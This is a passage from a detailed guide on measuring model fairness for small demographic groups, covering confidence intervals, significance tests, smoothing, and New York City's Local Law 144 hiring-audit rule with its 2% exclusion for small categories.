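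The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is unreliable for small groups. When a model is right about three people out of three, the part under the square root is zero, so the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from census data, where a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. One group, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other", had two members. The textbook method put the gap between their rate of high-income predictions and everyone else's at 19.2 to 20.4 points, which is far too precise for two people. Bootstrapping gave the same range. A method designed for small samples gave a range from 19 points below everyone else to 49 points above.

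### Tests that adapt to group size

Many evaluators instead use a fixed threshold, such as flagging any gap above 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues show that this can produce both false alarms and missed gaps. When they split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 random ways, one small group's gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits. In the census data, a large group's gap was too consistent to be chance but fell below the threshold.

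Their alternative chooses between two tests by counting the people inside and outside the group who received each prediction. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the textbook large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and then updates those plausibilities with the four counts. The software draws many plausible sets of rates, calculates the gap for each and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the test reports a gap. The threshold of 30 is a rule of thumb, but in the census data the number of violations hardly changed for any threshold from 10 to 1,000.

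The method also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model gives 30% of all people an unfavorable prediction, a group of 10 needs at least 6 unfavorable predictions before the test reports a disadvantage. If that overall rate is 50%, the group needs 9. If it is 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in any group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member gets an unfavorable prediction.

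Ferrara and colleagues mostly compared rates of favorable predictions, which are calculated from everyone in a group. Intervals were wider for true positive rates. The Bayesian test also depends on its starting assumption, which can noticeably change the result for a group of two but hardly matters for a group of several hundred.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a test that calculates how often a group of the same size would score as low as the observed score, or lower, if the model were as accurate for it as for a reference group. If the reference accuracy is 92%, a score of 12 out of 20 or lower would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A score of 17 or lower would occur about one time in five, so a score of 17 is weak evidence of a gap. The test treats the reference accuracy as exact, so the reference group needs to be large.

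The choice of test can determine whether a gap is detected. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests on simulated data with 500 people. One shuffled the group labels to see what gaps chance would produce, and it rarely detected the real gap, whatever the size of the smaller group. The other checked whether the model's average error was stable across groups, and it detected the gap reliably even when the smaller group had 100 people.

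Testing many groups raises the chance of false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with people outside it instead of with every other group, so nine racial groups need 9 tests instead of 36. They then apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. If a gap is no longer significant after the correction, the evaluator should call it unresolved.

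### The smallest gap the sample could detect

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a gap worth worrying about. The evaluator can estimate this before running the model. A group with an expected rate *p* and *n* people has a variance due to chance of *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the two groups' variances are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the smallest gap that a standard test would find 80% of the time is approximately

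$$2.8\sqrt{v_1+v_2}$$

The evaluator has to guess the rates, perhaps from an earlier test. Suppose the health agency expects its model to classify about 80% of the 96 people in its second-smallest group correctly, and compares them with a very large group. The smallest gap in accuracy it could expect to detect is about 11 points. If only 29 of the 96 have public insurance and the model correctly identifies about 70% of them, the smallest detectable gap in true positive rate is about 24 points.

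*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used simulated data to measure how often a test found a gap between groups to be statistically significant. The simulation was set up so that a model would find 85% of actual positives in a large reference group and 70% in each small group, a gap of 15 points. The last column below is calculated from the formula above, using a rate of 70% in the small group.

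| Actual positives in the small group (approximate) | Share of groups in which the test found the 15-point gap | Smallest gap detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 57 points |
| 10 | 23% | 41 points |
| 30 | 52% | 23 points |
| 50 | 58% | 18 points |
| 80 | 85% | 14 points |
| 120 | 95% | 12 points |

With five positives, the test was almost useless. It detected the gap in 9% of groups, hardly more than the roughly 7% of groups in which it found a gap when there was none, in a companion simulation. The researchers calculated these figures on the records used to train the models, but sample size limits a test on separate records in the same way. The figures apply only to a 15-point gap, and each row is based on about 60 simulated groups.

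The left-hand column counts actual positives. If one person in ten is positive, a group needs about 1,200 members to include 120 positives. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about the equalized odds difference. They audited models on synthetic data for 16 medical prediction tasks, using 15 patient characteristics such as race, income and housing. The number of tasks in which a characteristic showed a significant gap correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the sample could detect. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups had enough data.

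### Collecting more records for small groups

If the smallest detectable gap is too large to be useful, the most direct remedy is to collect more data. Estimating a rate near 60% to within 10 points requires about 92 people. Estimating it to within 5 points requires about 370, and to within 3 points about 1,000. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people, and someone has to establish the true outcome for each of them.

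The evaluator doesn't have to enlarge the whole test set. Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set by sampling 35 positive examples of each of 11 labels from each of the five most common racial groups, or all of them if there were fewer. The test set had only 1,757 images, out of more than 41,000, but that was enough to show a significant difference between racial groups in how often the model wrongly labeled an X-ray as showing no disease. This design didn't help smaller racial groups, which were not part of the test set.

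Oversampling a group distorts overall accuracy unless the evaluator reweights the records. In the earlier example, group C had 200 of the 10,000 test records and an accuracy of 60%. If the evaluator adds 800 more records from C and the group's accuracy stays at 60%, its interval narrows from 53–67% to 57–63%. But overall accuracy appears to fall from 90.8% to 88.5%, because C now makes up 9% of the test data. Counting each of C's 1,000 records as one-fifth of a record restores its 2% share and returns overall accuracy to 90.8%. If the evaluator also sets quotas for positives, the weights must also restore each group's original mix of outcomes.

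This method assumes that the extra records resemble the people the system will serve. Records from another hospital or an earlier year may not.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

When more records aren't available, an evaluator can use information from other groups to make a small group's estimate more stable. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one statistical model to results from many groups at once. An estimate for older Native American women, for example, can draw on results for older people, for Native American people and for women. The paper reports that this gives usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 people and is considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately.

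Briscoe and colleagues use a simpler method called cross-prior smoothing. It adds a few imaginary people to the small group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as everyone else. If the model is right about *k* of *n* people in the group, *r* is its accuracy for everyone else and *λ* is the number of imaginary people, the smoothed accuracy is

$$\frac{k+\lambda r}{n+\lambda}$$

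The researchers repeatedly drew small samples from groups whose full results they knew. For samples of 5 to 150 people, smoothing brought the estimates closer, on average, to the full results for all 15 metrics tested. Values of *λ* between 5 and 20 worked well. Smoothing also makes undefined rates much rarer.

This drawback is serious in a fairness evaluation, because smoothing pulls every group's measured accuracy toward that of the others. The model was right for 12 of the 20 people in the group. If its accuracy for everyone else is 91.4%, smoothing with *λ* = 10 raises the group's measured accuracy to 70% and shrinks the apparent gap from 31 points to 21. If the model really is 60% accurate for this group, smoothing has hidden a third of the gap. With 200 people and the same raw accuracy, the smoothed figure is 61.5%, so the distortion is small. Smoothing can reduce average error across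 many groups and still understate the problem in the group that differs most, so the evaluator should always print the raw counts beside a smoothed estimate.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, developed another approach for a model that helped a US health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. Their earlier analysis had pooled everyone who was neither white nor Black, including Asian and American Indian patients, and they concluded that the result for this category had little use. The new method starts from the error rate for all patients:

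$$\text{group's miss rate} = \text{overall miss rate} \times \frac{\text{group's share of missed positives}}{\text{group's share of all positives}}$$

If a model misses 20% of all positives, and a group makes up 2% of positives but 4% of those missed, its miss rate is 40%. The method gains information by estimating these shares with many more records, including records from patients who never received a prediction and whose outcomes are unknown. The equation alone adds none. In simulations, the earlier method often had too little data to produce an estimate for small groups, while the new one always produced an estimate and its results varied less. The outside records helped only in more complicated simulations.

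To use those extra records, Wastvedt and colleagues assume that once a patient's recorded traits are known, also knowing the patient's group does not help predict their risk if untreated. This may be false if the records omit something that differs between groups, such as exposure at work. Their simulations suggest that the method still works under some violations of the assumption, but an evaluator should state the assumption and ask someone who knows the patients whether it is plausible.

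### Evidence other than statistics

No calculation will give a precise error rate for a group of three people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking instead at evidence of how the decision is made: which inputs the model uses, how a protected attribute could affect them, and what staff do with the predictions.

Suppose the insurance model relies heavily on clinic visits, and members of one small group mostly use clinics that don't send their records to the agency. A reviewer can predict, before seeing any errors, that the model will miss people in this group. The agency can then add the missing visits and check whether the model's predictions change. Erdman and colleagues offer the same kind of evidence when they explain false alarms on children's X-rays by the larger size of young children's hearts relative to the chest. Staff can also read the files of all three people and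 record why the model was right or wrong about each.

This evidence can justify fixing a problem before there is a statistically significant result. It can't be used to estimate how often the model will be wrong, and a reviewer who finds no problem may have missed one.

### Applying the same standard to every group

Whichever method evaluators choose, they must still decide how much evidence to demand, which is partly a moral question. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a few attributes can define 2,592 combined groups. If the health agency's 30,000 test records were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 12 people. Evaluators could demand less evidence for small groups, but these often include the people fairness evaluations are meant to protect.

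The researchers set out three requirements for a fairness measure. It should not set a lower standard for some groups, particularly disadvantaged ones. It should apply one idea of fairness, without exceptions for small numbers of people. And it should not reward evaluators for having less data. Dropping a group fails the last requirement when the score is the largest gap, because leaving a group out can only shrink that gap or leave it unchanged.

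Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a 2018 proposal by Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the largest permitted result is 0.01, no group below 1% of the population can fail. The agency's group of 96 people makes up 0.32% of its records, so the model would pass even if it were wrong about all of them.

Their own proposal is to test whether a model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well. What they call the optimist's test presumes that the model meets the required accuracy until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist's test presumes that it fails until the data show that it passes. Suppose the required accuracy is 70%. If the model makes 12 correct predictions out of 20, their range for its accuracy is 42% to 78%. That range includes 70%, so the optimist can't reject the model and the pessimist can't approve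 it. For 120 out of 200, the range is 54% to 66%, and the model fails both tests.

The optimist's test can reward an evaluator for not collecting data, since the model in this example passes with 20 people and fails with 200. In experiments on standard datasets, scores under both tests tended to rise when the researchers added records from the group that determined the score. But they also retrained the models on those records, which may have improved the models. Extra records used only for testing would not have that effect. The pessimist's test does not reward evaluators for having less data, but it may fail a model that serves a small group well. It is the better choice when errors can do serious harm. Evaluators should use Wilson intervals with it, because the researchers' simpler formula would pass a model that made three correct predictions out of three.

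### Choosing between "no gap found", "gap found" and "cannot tell"

A decision rule can apply the same standard to every group and still allow for uncertainty. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a comparison group and the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin. Choosing the best-served group for comparison after seeing the results would bring back the overstatement that Lum and colleagues describe.

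The evaluator then needs an interval for the gap itself. Let *p*₁ be the comparison group's rate, with a Wilson interval from *l*₁ to *u*₁, and *p*₂ the small group's rate, with an interval from *l*₂ to *u*₂. The gap is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and its interval runs from

$$(p_1-p_2)-\sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad (p_1-p_2)+\sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2+(p_2-l_2)^2}$$

The rule has three steps:

1. If the upper end is below the margin, report "no gap found", meaning no gap large enough to matter.
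2. Otherwise, if the lower end is above zero, report "gap found".
3. Otherwise, or if the rate is undefined, report "cannot tell".

The table applies the rule with a margin of 5 points. The comparison group has 7,000 people and an accuracy of 92%.

| Correct predictions in the other group | Measured gap | 95% interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,520 of 2,800 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.3 | No gap found |
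| 184 of 200 | 0 points | −3.1 to 4.6 | No gap found |
| 170 of 200 | 7 points | 2.7 to 12.6 | Gap found |
| 12 of 20 | 32 points | 14 to 53 | Gap found |
| 17 of 20 | 7 points | −3 to 28 | Cannot tell |
| 3 of 3 | −8 points | −9 to 48 | Cannot tell |

A negative gap means the model did better on the other group. A measured gap of 7 points gives "gap found" with 200 people but "cannot tell" with 20. The three people for whom the model made no mistakes also count as "cannot tell", because the data are compatible with a gap of up to 48 points. In the first row, the model is very likely a little less accurate for the group, so the evaluator should publish the interval beside the result. The evaluator can look for gaps that favor the small group by swapping the two groups and applying the rule again.

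Evaluators who correct for testing many groups should widen the intervals before applying the rule. Some groups will then move to "cannot tell" from both "gap found" and "no gap found".

The evaluator must report "cannot tell" because readers will otherwise assume that a group with no reported disparity has none. Roy and colleagues note that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the audit may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect anything, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a score that can cause the same confusion. It counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain, so a group with too little data scores zero, just like a group with no gap. The paper therefore recommends publishing raw gaps, intervals, group sizes and detection limits with the score,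 and treating groups without a significant result as unresolved.

The agency can also use the label to decide what to do next. For the group with 17 correct predictions out of 20, it could collect more test records, send uncertain cases to staff, or look for a cause in the model's inputs. If the agency counted "cannot tell" as a pass, it could approve the model for any group by testing it on very few people.

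## Applying a minimum group size in a hiring audit

New York City's rules for hiring software include a minimum group size. Employers who screen applicants with such software must publish a yearly audit comparing how often it selects people of different races and sexes. If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out that category's impact ratio.

### What the law requires

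Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to assess candidates for hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. DCWP began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

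The auditor calculates a selection rate (or a scoring rate, if the tool only scores people) and an impact ratio for each category. There are two sex categories, seven race or ethnicity categories, and 14 intersectional categories that combine sex with race or ethnicity.

Section 5-301(d) of *The Rules of the City of New York* contains the exception for small categories. An auditor who uses it must publish in the summary the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category, and their selection or scoring rate. This exception omits much less than leaving a group out of test data does, because the applicants stay in the data and only their comparison with the most selected category is missing.

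DCWP's guide describes the exception more loosely. It says auditors can exclude a category below 2% from "the required calculations", which elsewhere in the guide include selection rates, and it doesn't mention the three disclosures at that point. An auditor who read only the guide might leave out more than the rule allows.

### Where the 2% figure comes from

DCWP added the exception to the final rule after a second round of public comments. It didn't explain in its notice why it chose 2%, but the figure likely comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. DCWP cites these guidelines in the notice as the model for its other calculations. Under the guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), employers should keep hiring records for each race or national origin group that makes up more than 2% of the labor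 force in the area.

The federal threshold is a share of local workers, while New York City's is a share of the audit data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of an area's workers but only 1% of a company's applicants. The federal guidelines call for records on that group, but a New York auditor could leave out its impact ratio. The low share of applicants may itself be a sign that the company recruits where few members of the group will see the job.

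According to a copy of the guidelines archived from the US Department of Labor, when a procedure seems to disadvantage a group but the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the procedure elsewhere, instead of dropping the comparison. If an employer has failed to keep the required data and employs few people from the group, the agencies may infer that its procedure harms the group.

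The same guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.80 benchmark that many people apply to impact ratios. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010).

The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that their requirements for justifying a selection procedure "radically deviate" from federal law, Mondaq reported. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis, an employment law firm.

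The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that a separate proposal covers the record-keeping requirements and must first go through public comment. The 2% threshold is one of those requirements, so it may outlast the four-fifths rule. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

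If the guidelines were rescinded, Title VII, the federal statute that lets workers challenge a hiring procedure that disadvantages their group, would remain in force. New York's 2% exception would also remain, because it is part of the city's own rule.

### The city's own example

DCWP's rule includes a worked example for a resume-screening tool, with an intersectional table covering 2,571 applicants. The rows below show white men (who have the highest selection rate), Black men, and the three categories that each make up less than 2% of applicants. The shares are calculated from the city's counts.

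| Category | Applicants | Share of the data | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.66% | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

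Native American or Alaska Native women have the only intersectional ratio below the federal benchmark of 0.80. The city includes this ratio in its table, but an auditor could leave it out under the 2% exception. The lowest ratio in the table would then be 0.806, for Black men, which is above the benchmark.

This would have no automatic legal effect, because Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio and requires no particular action after a bad result, though employers must still obey anti-discrimination laws. But a job applicant or buyer who knew the four-fifths rule would get a better impression of the tool from the shorter table.

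However, an impact ratio of 0.789 is weak evidence that the tool disadvantages these women. If it had selected one more of the 17, their ratio would have been 0.90, and with one fewer it would have been 0.68. The 95% interval for their selection rate, calculated with the Wilson formula given earlier, runs from about 22% to 64%. Dividing both ends by the rate for white men gives impact ratios from 0.41 to 1.23, so the data are compatible with the tool selecting Native American women less than half as often as white men or more often than white men.

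With a margin of 5 points, the rule for choosing between "gap found" and "cannot tell" gives "cannot tell" for Native American women, whose measured gap with white men is 11 points, with an interval from −12 to 31 points. The gap for Black men is slightly smaller, at 10 points, but its interval runs from 2 to 18 points, so the result is "gap found". Of these two groups, only Black men pass the four-fifths rule, yet the evidence of a disadvantage is stronger for them. If the auditor corrected for comparing 13 categories with white men, the intervals would be wider and the result for Black men would also be "cannot tell".

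The exception also has a good statistical rationale. A tiny category that happens to have the highest selection rate changes every other category's impact ratio. If the tool had selected 12 of the 17 Native American women, their rate would have been 71%. The ratio for white men would have fallen to 0.74 and the ratio for Black men to 0.60, even though their own selection rates were unchanged. Ignoring the small category when choosing the highest rate as the denominator prevents this. The rule doesn't state explicitly whether an excluded category can still set the highest rate, so auditors should explain which denominator they used.

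### Why a percentage is a poor cut-off

The reliability of a category's selection rate depends mainly on how many people are in the category, not on their share of the data. For audits of different sizes, the table shows the largest category an auditor could leave out, with a rough margin of error for a selection rate near 50%.

| Applicants in the audit | Largest category below 2% | Margin of error |
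|---|---|---|
| 168 | 3 | 37 points |
| 2,571 | 51 | 13 points |
| 100,000 | 1,999 | 2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 19,999 | 0.7 points |

The first row matches the city's second example, in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and women are separate categories of four people each. Each category is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must publish both ratios. The men's ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.67, because three of the men and two of the women scored above the median. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of almost 20,000 people, even though its selection rate would be known to within a percentage point.

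Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. The rule lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. If ten employers each had the same results as in the first example, the combined data would include 170 Native American women, 70 of them selected. The interval for their gap with white men would be about 3 to 18 points, which is fairly strong evidence of a disadvantage. But the women would still make up 0.66% of the data, so the auditor could still leave out their ratio.

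A cut-off set as a number of people, like the 25 or 100 records used in the studies described earlier, would have allowed the ratio to be reported once the group's count in the combined data passed it.

### The objection from Eticas

Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, wants the city to remove the exception. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the law systematically excludes several communities it should protect, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. They support this with 2020 census figures for New York City. The table shows the categories that fall below 2% when split by sex. The last column adds the figures for women and men.

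| Category | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| Some other race | 0.70% | 0.67% | 1.37% |
| Two or more races | 1.83% | 1.57% | 3.40% |

Eticas has a commercial interest in these rules. Galdon Clavell is its founder and chief executive, and the paper promotes ITACA_144, the firm's software for complying with Local Law 144, along with a product that runs more tests. But removing the exception would bring Eticas little extra work, because auditors already have to calculate the selection rate and would only need to divide it by another number.

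The city's rule allows auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data but never requires it, so the claim of systematic exclusion is too strong. People of two or more races make up 3.4% of the city. An auditor whose applicants matched the census would have to report a ratio for this group as a race category, and could leave it out only when splitting it by sex. "Some other race" is missing because it isn't one of the rule's seven race and ethnicity categories, so removing the 2% exception would not add it.

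The threshold applies to applicants rather than residents. In the city's first example, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants make up 4.6% of the race table, so an auditor must give their ratio. Census figures can help identify which groups are at risk of being left out, but the mix of applicants differs from audit to audit.

The disclosures weaken the objection further. If an auditor left Native American women out of the first example, the summary would still have to report their 17 applicants and 41% selection rate. A reader could divide that rate by the 52% for white men to get a ratio of 0.79. The reader could also work out that about 7 of the 17 were selected and use those counts to calculate an interval.

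Counts are also useful for checking the rest of an audit. In the city's example, the race table lists 13 more Hispanic or Latino applicants and 32 more selections than the intersectional table. With the intersectional counts, the Hispanic or Latino selection rate falls from 50% to 43.5%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

Eticas has a stronger case about the smallest groups. If applicants matched the census, an audit would need about 90,000 people to include 100 Native American women, and they would still be far below 2% of the total. An auditor could therefore leave out their ratio every year, however large the audit became. The omission matters even when the summary contains the numbers needed to calculate the ratio, because few job applicants will do the calculation themselves.

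If the city only removed the exception, employers would have to publish ratios for categories of three or four people but wouldn't have to show how uncertain those ratios were, because the city's rule doesn't require intervals. It would be better to require the ratio, the count and an interval for every category, and to let auditors keep very small categories out of the denominator. Auditors can already do most of this voluntarily, since DCWP describes its requirements as minimums.

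### What published audits show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these audits. The city keeps no public collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites. They found 116 audits from 31 organizations, published between July 2023 and early November 2024.

They report that the 2% exception "frequently" led auditors to leave out impact ratios for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. This supports the main point of the Eticas objection, although auditors could have chosen to include those ratios. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), examined 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 20% of those ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

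Many audits had very few or no applicants from these groups, and a category with no applicants has no selection rate to publish, so the 20% is not a count of exclusions under the 2% rule. It is also unclear how often auditors who used the exception gave the reason, the number of applicants and the rate. Gerchick and colleagues have published a dataset with the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each category, so another researcher could check at least how often auditors gave the number of applicants and the rate.

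Their findings show that auditors disagree about the denominator. An impact ratio should never be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was, generally because auditors differed on which categories could count as the most selected. A reader who wants to calculate a missing ratio should therefore first check which category the auditor used as the denominator for the other ratios.

A larger group is left out because the employer doesn't know their race or sex. The auditor must publish how many of these people there are but doesn't have to give their selection rate, so readers learn less about them than about a category left out under the 2% exception. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data outnumbered those with complete records.

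To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible rates for each category if everyone with missing information belonged to it. If a category has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* people have missing information, its selection rate must lie between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The city's first example has 250 people of unknown race or sex. In the extreme case where all of them were Native American women, the selection rate for those women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. If the 250 had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, about two would be Native American women. Their category would then have 19 people, with 7 to 9 selected. Its impact ratio would be between 0.71 and 0.91, so in a category this small, even two missing records can determine whether the ratio is above or below 0.80.

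Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing information had the same demographic mix as the known applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish these ranges, along with the selection rate for people with missing information.

Combining several years of audits, as the federal guidelines suggest, could give small categories more people. But employers often replaced an old audit with the new one at the same web address, and some audits from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as those from 2023. Anyone adding up the counts needs saved copies of the old audits, as well as the dates of the data to avoid counting the same applicants twice.

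### Whether the city checks the disclosures

The exception is reasonably safe only if auditors publish what the rule requires and someone notices when they don't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the published audits of 32 companies, after DCWP had reviewed the same audits and found one problem.

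Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. Neither account specifies how many of the 17 potential violations, if any, concerned the 2% exception. But if DCWP missed most of the potential violations in audits it had chosen to review, an employer that left out a small category's count would probably not have been caught.

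Complaints were an unreliable safeguard too. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, and 75% never reached DCWP. In one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Readers of an audit should therefore check the three disclosures themselves rather than assume the city has done so.

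### Changes in 2026

The 2% exception appears unchanged. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, lists the version that took effect in July 2023 and shows no later amendment. A city law from January 2026, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), doesn't change the audits. It orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them.

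A federal change could cause more trouble because New York's rule has no list of racial categories of its own. It defines a category as one that employers must report on the EEO-1, a yearly federal form on the race, ethnicity and sex of a company's workers. The EEOC proposed ending the form in July 2026 (EEOC, 2026) and voted 2–1 on December 8 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

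Once employers no longer have to report any categories on the EEO-1, it may be unclear which ones a New York audit must cover. An employer might argue that none are required, or an auditor might merge small groups until no category falls below 2%. The city could prevent both by writing the seven existing categories into its own rule. Until it does, auditors can keep using those seven, which also lets readers compare new audits with old ones.

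## Judging the reasons for an exclusion and reporting it

An auditor in New York who leaves out a small category's ratio has to publish a reason. Any evaluator who excludes a group should also publish a reason, so that readers can judge whether it justifies removing people from the test data or only a milder step, such as withholding a figure.

### The case against test exclusion

In their 2024 study of health insurance predictions, Simson and colleagues "strongly discourage" excluding groups in any system. They warn that excluding them from testing could do even more harm than excluding them from training.

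The main objection is that the system's predictions still affect the people left out. A local government might use a model that predicts insurance coverage to find residents who need help getting insured. As Simson and colleagues point out, someone the model wrongly labels as covered could miss out on that help. If the test data include nobody from that person's group, the test results can't show the government how often this happens in the group.

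The excluded groups are also often the ones that fairness law protects. In their survey of research papers, Simson and colleagues argue that protected attributes are by definition linked to vulnerability, so dropping the smaller groups usually means discarding data on disadvantaged minorities. Dropping a group also removes every subgroup within it, so an analyst who deletes the data on Native American people can no longer test the model on Native American women. Few datasets record religion or disability, and when one does, an analyst can still drop the smallest religious or disability groups.

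Critics also worry that each omission makes the next one easier. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with published results has to use the same groups as the earlier papers, and an analyst who reuses someone's code also reuses its filters. The COMPAS counts described earlier are consistent with this, but they don't show that researchers copied one another. This argument is plausible but has less evidence than the other two.

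The main objection doesn't apply when a system never makes predictions about the excluded group, because leaving that group out of the test does its members no harm. A ban covering "any system" therefore goes too far. In 2025 Simson and colleagues gave softer advice about exclusion from training, recommending against it "in most real-world scenarios".

### Reasons other than small numbers

An evaluator can deal with small samples by publishing intervals and reporting "cannot tell" where necessary. The table covers the other common reasons.

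| Reason | Does it justify removing people from the test data? | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Only if the evaluator may no longer use the records | Limiting who sees the group's result |
| Danger in collecting group labels | No | Testing everyone without the labels |
| Unreliable group labels | No | Checking a sample of labels and publishing a warning |
| Group outside the intended use | Yes, if the system can't be used on the group | Main results that cover only the people the system serves |
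| Metric built for two groups | No | Choosing another metric |
| Convenience | No | A short summary with the full results attached |

Privacy is mostly a reason to be careful about publication. The health agency already holds the records of the three people in its smallest group, so an authorized analyst can calculate a result for them without revealing anything to outsiders. But if the agency published that the model was wrong about all three, anyone who learned the prediction for one of them could work out whether that person had public insurance.

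Leaving that cell blank may not be enough, because if the agency publishes the number of correct predictions overall and for the other eight groups, a reader can find the missing number by subtraction. The agency can instead publish one combined figure for the 99 people in its two smallest groups and keep the separate figures for internal reviewers and regulators. Deleting records is justified only when the evaluator has lost the right to use them, for example because people withdrew consent. The report should then say how many records the evaluator deleted.

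Collecting demographic data can also endanger the people it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of immigration status, which the US government can use to detain and deport people. Even if an organization never asks about immigration status, country of birth and language can help someone infer it. They also warn that organizations may use sensitive data in ways people did not expect, or expand surveillance in the name of fairness.

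These are good reasons not to ask for a label, but they don't justify removing anyone from the test data. If the agency doesn't record immigration status, immigrants' records can stay in the test data, and the model's errors on them still count toward overall accuracy. But nobody can calculate a separate result for immigrants, and that kind of gap can be serious. Andrus and Villeneuve note that many state and local governments did not record race in their early COVID-19 data, which largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

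An evaluator who needs the labels can reduce the danger by asking only a sample of volunteers, storing their answers apart from their case files, and deleting the answers after the test. Members of the group should have a say in whether collecting the labels is worth the risk. Evaluators should also check whether avoiding the labels protects the group or the company. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, some companies avoid demographic data because discovering discrimination without a plan to fix it could expose them to lawsuits.

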